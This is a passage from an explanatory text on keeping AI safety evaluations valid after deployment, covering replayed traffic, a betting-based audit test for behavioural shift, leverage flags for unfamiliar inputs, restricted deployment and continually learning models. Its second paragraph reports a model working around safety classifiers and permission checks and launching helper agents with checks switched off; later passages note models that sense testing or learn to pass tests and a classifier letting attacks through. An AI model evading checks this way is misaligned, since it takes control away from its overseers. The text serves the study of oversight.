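The remaining weakness is the feedback loop, because the history in each conversation includes the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them. If each reply by the new model had a 10 percent chance of leading the user somewhere else, only 35 percent of ten-turn histories would have happened the same way. For agents, the record holds results only for the commands the old agent gave, so the developer has to simulate the result when the new agent tries something else. A more capable model will also attract people with new purposes, whose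 conversations are not in last month's traffic.

Some developers therefore continue to monitor their models in real use. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. This rate is hard to compare with Zhang's figures, which count sessions rather than outputs. If an agent produced 500 outputs per session and the cases occurred independently, a rate of 0.01 percent per output would affect almost 5 percent of sessions.

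### Detecting that behaviour has changed

Measurements also go out of date when the system changes. A provider may fine-tune a model, alter its system prompt or replace it without telling anyone, and an outside auditor sees only the answers.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. They then bet imaginary money that the two sets of scores differ. Starting with a wealth of 1, they multiply it after each prompt by

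$$\frac{1 + \phi(s) - \phi(s')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of the original and current answers and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores to bet on. If behaviour hasn't changed by more than $\varepsilon$, no way of betting makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore look at the result after every prompt and raise the alarm at 20.

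Suppose the original model gives a toxic answer 2 percent of the time and the current one 10 percent. Let $\phi$ be 0.4 for a clean answer and −0.4 for a toxic one, with $\varepsilon = 0$. The wealth is multiplied by 1.8 when only the current answer is toxic, falls to a fifth of its value when only the original one is, and otherwise stays the same. It typically grows by about 3 percent per prompt and reaches 20 after about 105 prompts.

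Richter and colleagues tested the method on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, after fine-tuning had removed their safety training to various degrees. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 samples.

Adding a tolerance can make the test miss changes that exceed it. In the toxicity example, the distance between the two models is 0.064 by the measure that the test uses, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. But with this tolerance the wealth typically shrinks by about 2 percent per prompt, so the alarm will probably never sound. The theorem that guarantees eventual detection applies only if the bets are profitable enough, and a change can exceed the tolerance without meeting that condition.

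An alarm is good evidence that something has changed, and a reason to repeat the full evaluation. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the test tracks only one score on one stream of prompts. If a model has become dangerous only in response to legal questions, a test on cooking questions will not detect the change, however long it runs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and narrower use

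A developer can also check each live input against the tests by computing its leverage from the network's activity. They can then send any input whose leverage exceeds a threshold to a person or a more cautious system. After the lopsided tests, the troublesome input $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ would stand out, with more than 200 times the average leverage of the test inputs.

A flag means that the error bound is too wide to be useful for this input. It doesn't mean that the answer will be harmful, and most flagged inputs will probably be unusual but harmless. For a service with a billion requests a day, flagging one in a million leaves people a thousand cases a day to read. An agent would also have to pause until someone had read its case, because a flag that arrives after the agent has deleted files is too late to prevent the deletion.

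The check can be informative even if it flags every live conversation in its first hour. Suppose one feature measures how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and this feature had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across 10,000 tests. If the only other feature is a constant, a live conversation with a reading of −1 has a leverage of 0.16, which is 800 times the average for the tests. If all live conversations had readings near −1, they would all set off the alarm. The alarm would be correct, because none of the tests covered what the model does when it believes the situation is real.

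Low leverage gives less comfort, since it can't reveal a missing feature or a dangerous combination of familiar ones.

The other option is to allow only inputs that the tests cover. An agent that reads a five-field form and chooses one of three replies has few feature directions, so a developer can test them thoroughly. Giving the same model a web browser and an open text box adds many more. Restriction improves coverage by removing deployment inputs instead of adding tests, and it is the only remedy here that can reduce a large $\kappa$ without new knowledge of the model.

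Developers of general models restrict topics and customers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Vetting customers makes attackers rarer among the people who write the prompts, but it does not screen the web pages and files that an approved customer's agent will read.

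A safeguard that blocks inputs is often a trained classifier, so it has untested directions of its own. If it stops 99 percent of the inputs it should block and attackers make a million attempts, 10,000 get through. Those are also likely to be the strangest inputs, and tests of the main model reveal least about how it handles them. A hard limit is easier to verify, because an agent without a delete command can't delete anything, whatever it reads.

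### Models that go on learning

All these remedies become harder to apply if the model keeps changing through use. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. A system can adapt within one conversation, carry stored notes between conversations, or change its own weights. The first two are already common, and researchers are working on the third.

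The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) counts only changes to the weights as continual learning, because a developer can delete a harmful note from a model's memory but doesn't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. The distinction also matters for the error bound, because once the weights change, the model follows a different rule from the one the old probes tested. Notes in memory can count as part of the input, so adding them leaves the rule unchanged and the old probes valid, although six months of notes may point in a direction that none of the probes covered.

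The initiative's example is a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, though nobody attacked it or decided that it should.

A simple model shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. Suppose that at release the developer knows the response in some direction with a standard error of 0.05, and that learning then shifts it by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variances add, so the standard error is 0.12 after a month and 0.39 after a year. To keep it below 0.1, the developer must test that direction again within 19 days. If the response instead shifts by 0.02 each day with the same sign, as it might with the refusals, it moves by 0.6 in a month.

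This is why persistent excitation requires energy in every window of time. Ordinary use renews the developer's knowledge in the directions that users excite. Uncertainty keeps growing in the other directions, including those excited by the rare and dangerous requests that testers originally worked hardest to cover. Learning from daily use doesn't correct the weights in those directions either. Like the adaptive controllers that burst, such a model could perform well for months while its response to an unusual request drifted.

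The initiative suggests drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation whenever the model moves too far from the version that passed. The developer then needs a distance measure that includes the directions users don't excite. A test like Richter and colleagues' could provide one if the auditor chose prompts to cover those directions instead of sampling prompts from traffic.

The initiative also raises the concern that a model will learn from the tests how to pass them. The developer can avoid that by testing a copy and then deleting it. Copies help less when each user's system learns separately, because there is no single model to test. If a developer examines the systems of 300 randomly chosen users and finds nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, 1 percent of all systems could still have gone bad, which is 10,000 systems if there are a million users.

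Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing every system after every change is infeasible. They propose running copies of a system through simulated histories before release to map how learning can change it, then using what each deployed system encounters to predict how it will change. In one of their examples, an attacker asks for a long series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons, each of which slightly shifts what the model refuses. To find that attack in advance, the tester would have to choose whole sequences of experiences to test, and there are far more of those than single prompts.
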